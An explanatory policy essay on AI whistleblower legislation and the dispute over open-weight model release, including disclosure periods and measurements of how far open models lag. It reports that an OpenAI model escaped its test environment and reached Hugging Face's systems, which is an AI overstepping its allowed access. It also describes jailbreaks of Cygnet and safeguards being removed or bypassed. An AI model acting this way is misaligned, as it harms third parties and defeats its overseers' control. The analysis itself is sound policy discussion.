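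A settlement would also be less embarrassing than it used to be. In May 2026 the SEC abandoned its more than fifty-year-old policy of barring companies that settle from denying its allegations. OpenAI could now pay a penalty and continue to insist that its contracts were lawful.

### New protection for AI employees

Even strict enforcement of the SEC's rule would not help an employee whose concern has nothing to do with securities. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, raised this problem with the Senate Judiciary Committee that September. His written testimony (Saunders, 2024) reproduced the June open letter, which included criticism of the same gap in the law.

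On 15 May 2025, Grassley and five other senators, including Schatz, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) to fill that gap. Three sponsors were Republicans and three were Democrats. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office justified the bill by citing AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements.

Most importantly, the bill would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give a recent example in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected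 an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. Under the bill, she would have needed only a reasonable belief that the danger met the standard. Federal employees have been protected on similar terms for decades, so judges have some experience applying them.

The bill would bar contracts that force future retaliation disputes into private arbitration. Paragraph 20 of OpenAI's release required arbitration for disputes generally. The bill's remedies are reinstatement, back pay and damages, according to a press release that Capitol Releases copied. These compensate people for retaliation, whereas the SEC's awards pay people for information whether or not their employer punished them.

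The bill protects internal reports and reports to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site. It apparently would not protect employees who went to a newspaper, although the open letter had asked for freedom to warn the public.

The other limit of a ban on retaliation is that it helps an employee only if she can show why her employer acted. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

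The tracker PolicySoup still listed the bill in committee in July 2026, and no later vote on it is publicly known. In June Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July because of the war with Iran (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026)). If the protections are not enacted through either bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

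California moved faster with SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models that took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars these developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, so services like OpenAI's Integrity Line are no longer voluntary.

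SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers a serious danger may not qualify. The danger must also arise from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself, catastrophic or not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards that critics had wanted.

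Even this protection may not last. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and Trahan, who had signed the letter to Altman with Warren, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft appears to be the Great American AI Act, which has its own whistleblower protections. Employees in California could therefore lose state protections and gain federal ones, depending on which state laws the final text overrides.

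## The argument over open-weight models in July 2024 and how it has fared

An employee's warning about a closed model may still help after launch, because the developer can withdraw the model, but a warning about an open-weight model has to come before release. In July 2024, even people who accepted this disagreed about what developers should be free to publish.

### The positions in July 2024

Mowshowitz took the hardest line. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, or train it further to change its behavior, and can remove the refusals its developer trained into it. He argued that a developer who publishes weights therefore also publishes "every easily doable fine tune" and has to judge whether those modified versions are safe. He held closed models to a similar standard. Users regularly "jailbreak" them with prompts that get past the safeguards, and he thought developers should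 assume a model will be jailbroken until a skilled attacker has tried for a week and failed.

His heading for the topic was "Open Weights are Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This", but his argument supports only a narrower claim, because a model too weak to cause serious harm passes his test however people modify it.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, strongly favoured openness by default. In a Twitter thread that he reposted on a forum on 31 July, he credited open source with decades of progress in software and with helping researchers study how models work inside. In the long term, he feared that AI would help attackers more than defenders, because it would speed up the invention of new weapons while human bodies stayed as vulnerable as ever. He thought people worried too much about terrorists and too little about states, such as a North Korea able to kill billions.

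He wrote that open models should ideally lag a year or two behind the best closed ones, so that the world could prepare for the risks. He believed this was already happening. If open models seemed likely to catch up, he would require a disclosure period before release, during which others could use the new model to build defences.

Mowshowitz summarised the thread on 18 July and listed "out of control replication" among the dangers the lag was meant to guard against, but Ngo gave that danger little weight. He thought a rogue open model spreading across the internet "wouldn't gain much power", and worried more about AI systems working inside influential institutions. A rule on open weights would not cover the many such systems that will be closed.

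Ngo's argument has a gap, because if human bodies are a fixed target, waiting a year does not make them any harder to attack. The wait helps only if somebody spends the year on defenses such as screening orders for dangerous DNA.

Other supporters of open release cared more about who would control AI. They included J.D. Vance, who became Donald Trump's running mate that week, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Vance wanted to curb the big technology companies, and Mowshowitz guessed that this was why Vance supported open models. Andreessen Horowitz's founders campaigned for what they called "little tech", the start-ups they invest in. A start-up that has downloaded a model doesn't depend on OpenAI or Google for access, and nobody can withdraw the model.

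This argument concerns power, so evidence of misuse does not refute it. Its weakness in 2024 was that the best-known open models came from Meta, which was itself one of the largest technology companies and could stop publishing them at any time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through Meta's own service.

### A waiting period or a ban

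Ngo took the idea of a disclosure period from Sam Marks, who had proposed it in 2023 in *Thoughts on open source AI*. Marks borrowed it from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw warns the people affected, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes. When Google broke SHA-1, a widely used cryptographic function, it allowed 90 days.

Marks's version for AI models works like this:

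1. Evaluators look for serious new harms that the model would make possible. They need everything its future users will have, including the ability to fine-tune it and to combine it with the best closed model.
2. The developer discloses any dangerous abilities to the government, a monitor or the parties at risk.
3. The developer and those parties strengthen defences. If the model writes very convincing fraudulent emails, for example, they make sure that a free tool can reliably detect them.
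4. Once someone certifies that society can withstand the model, the developer may release it.

Marks left open who would evaluate or certify. He also departed from security practice by not letting the developer set a deadline, so a model would stay private for ten years if a defence took that long. He saw that this would let other parties delay, and suggested fining companies that did.

He only about half endorsed the plan. If models soon became able to cause catastrophes that nobody could defend against, he wrote, the plan would amount to "a ban on open source AI with extra steps". If the danger was further off, as supporters of openness tended to believe, the evaluators would find nothing dangerous and the developer could release the model at once. He thought Meta's Llama 2 would have passed without any new defences.

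A commenter replied that the plan would in effect ban even models far behind the frontier. The commenter argued that evaluators could not rule out every new harm if they had to consider every possible modification, that only companies as rich as Meta could afford to try, and that nobody had a reason to strengthen defences or give final approval. Marks answered that the rule would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. This would spare most small developers, which is important because Hugging Face alone hosts more than 200,000 text-generating models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). But it does not address the difficulty of ruling out every harm or the lack of incentives to strengthen defences and approve models.

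Ngo suggested amending this to a wait of fixed length, because he feared that red tape and special interests would otherwise stall the release. A company that knows the release date has a reason to prepare, and it cannot keep the model private by doing nothing. The drawback is that the model comes out on that date even if nobody has found a defence. Ngo noted that almost everyone wants great care over models that can design new weapons of mass destruction, but he did not explain how a fixed wait would handle such a model.

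### Cygnet and SB 1047

The same problem came up that week in the argument over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to give "reasonable assurance" that the models would not cause a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Gray Swan, a security start-up, had just released Cygnet, a small model designed to resist jailbreaks. Pliny, a pseudonymous hobbyist who jailbreaks almost every new model within a day or two, jailbroke Cygnet too. Dean Ball, a policy writer critical of the bill, asked whether Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues at Gray Swan could have "reasonably foreseen" this. The question was pointed because Hendrycks also ran the Center for AI Safety, which had helped draft the bill.

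Mowshowitz replied that the bill did not cover Cygnet. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Gray Swan had built Cygnet on a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters, which Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this model took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7 × 10^23, operations, which is about 1/140 of the threshold. Even if both models had been enormous, he added, Meta would have been responsible unless Gray Swan had done enough further training to qualify separately.

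He also answered Ball's question, arguing that if someone breaks almost every model within two days, a developer can foresee that someone will break the next one.

Mowshowitz was right about Cygnet. Ball had also blurred the difference between foreseeing a jailbreak and foreseeing a catastrophe, and the bill was about catastrophes. Mowshowitz said he would happily swear under penalty of perjury that a fully jailbroken Cygnet was not catastrophically dangerous.

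For larger models, though, his answer gives Ball's side a better objection than the one Ball made. A developer who must assume that its safeguards will fail can give assurance only if the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe or the world has defences against it. The first condition gets harder to meet with every generation of models, and the second is mostly outside the developer's control. SB 1047 did not ban open weights, but it might have had that effect for a sufficiently capable model. The real disagreement between Ball and Mowshowitz is over whether anyone should publish such a model, since Mowshowitz would say that nobody should.

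### How far behind open models are

Ngo's position depends on how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones. A year or two was a fair description of this lag in 2023, when Marks judged Llama 2 to be slightly worse than GPT-3.5, a closed model from 20 months earlier.

A 2026 study measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's open model R1 passed several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. The lag was smallest around then and has since grown. The study puts it at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions are not publicly available, and 4 to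 6 months on public ones.

The private figure is probably closer to the truth, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has observed that open models do surprisingly well on many benchmarks but fall far behind on a few unusual ones. But testing can also exaggerate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, where faulty set-ups can lower the scores.

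With a lag of 8 to 10 months, a disclosure period would have to add between 2 months (12 − 10) and 16 months (24 − 8) to restore Ngo's ideal of 12 to 24 months.

Other measurements imply longer delays. In May 2026 Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its index of general ability. In July the British government's AI Security Institute reported a lag of 4 to 7 months for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure for the same skills, dated 16 October, of 6 to 7 months.

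| Measurement (2026) | Lag in months | Delay needed for a lag of 12 to 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 17-benchmark study, private benchmarks | 8–10 | 2–16 |
| 17-benchmark study, public benchmarks | 4–6 | 6–20 |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 | 8–20 |
| UK AISI, hacking skills | 4–7 | 5–20 |
| Epoch AI, hacking skills | 6–7 | 5–18 |

The lag is shorter than Ngo wanted on all of these measurements. It is less clear that his condition for a mandatory wait has been met, since open models are not obviously about to catch up. He seems not to have considered that the lag might settle at half his ideal length.

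The arithmetic also depends on a government being able to impose the delay. The leading open models of 2026 are Chinese, and an American law could not make their developers wait. One developer, Z.ai, did so voluntarily. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime it gave selected security partners access. Ngo had proposed much the same kind of fixed disclosure period, but two weeks was far too short to restore the lag he wanted.

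### Safeguards after release

Mowshowitz has been largely right on the technical question. UK AISI says that anyone who has a model's weights can often easily reverse the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Its testers hardly needed to do this with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task, because they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

GLM-5.3 suggests that even his test may be too lenient. Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all its gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same underlying model. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn real security flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, and the company says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Anyone who had judged GLM-5.2 by its own scores would have underestimated what a well-funded group could make from it. Few groups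 could repeat Z.ai's work, so the modification was hardly "easily doable", but evaluators would have to decide how much skill and money to assume such groups have.

GLM-5.3's results also show why the lag is hard to state as one number. It narrowly beat the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, but trailed them on ExploitBench, where they scored 78.0 and 76.5. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. If attackers can work that fast, part of the preparation Ngo had in mind must be getting fixes to users sooner.

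Closed models have not been safe either. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were under their developer's control, at least in principle. When Hugging Face investigated, safeguards prevented it from using leading American models, so it used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from open models, and it also gives closed developers a reason to offer trusted defenders fuller access.

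### The dispute in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 24 July a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and a16z published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights spread the benefits of AI, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let many more people find and fix flaws. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August, including OpenAI, which signed later than most.

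The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They asked governments to avoid "premature restrictions" but did not explain when a restriction would no longer be premature. Many of them also sell chips, hosting or software that free models make more useful.

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that nobody can revoke or update weights after release. Nvidia replied that misuse is not unique to open systems. That is true, but it does not answer Amodei's point, which Nvidia conceded in the letter it signed.

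Ball, who had by then joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures, objected to open models on economic grounds. He wrote in a post quoted by cloudmagazin (2026) that they are "inherently decelerationist" because investors will not spend billions on a new model if a free one soon matches it. OpenAI sells closed models, so he has an interest in the argument. People who want AI to develop more slowly might see that effect as a benefit.

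Lambert had opposed a general ban in April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and limited access to a few partners. Lambert pointed out that people had expected disaster from open versions of GPT-2 and GPT-4 too. He called a delay of 6 to 18 months between a closed lab and the open community "a total blessing", though he allowed that hacking might be a red line. He estimated, very roughly, that running an open model of Mythos's size would take about a hundred specialised chips and cost $10,000 a day, which would exclude most amateurs.

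Cost now looks like a weaker barrier than he suggested. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, compared with about $85 with the comparable closed models. These are prices for renting a model from its developer, who could in principle watch for abuse. An attacker who wants complete privacy still has to pay for the hardware. The two open models were also much less capable than Mythos.

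Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, shared most of Mowshowitz's fears but reached a different conclusion. He expected open weights to prove unsustainable, yet advised people worried about AI not to fight them in advance. The best closed models are about six months ahead, which gives some warning, and he predicted that governments would act quickly after a first, fairly small disaster. He argued that campaigning for a ban before then would use up political goodwill and fail. He thought the best counterargument was that AI might improve so fast that the first serious biological attack is already huge.

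Another difficulty is that a ban after the first disaster would stop new releases but leave the model that caused it in circulation, and people would keep finding better ways to use it. Alexander's plan works if that model could not do much more harm than it already has. GLM-5.3 improved with further training, which is a reason to doubt this.

In Congress, the argument is now mainly about China. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report which found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen compared the adoption of these models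 with the spread of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which took years and billions of dollars to remove from American networks.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A company can run an open model on its own computers without sending any data to the developer, and the developer cannot switch it off. The chairmen are more convincing when they warn that a model's behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. They do not reject open weights as such, and their first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative. A bill that advanced in Congress in September similarly aimed to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

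Ngo predicted that the future of open models would depend on how the American national security establishment responded to advanced AI. So far it has focused more on where models come from than on how long their developers should wait. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing powerful new models does not cover open ones.
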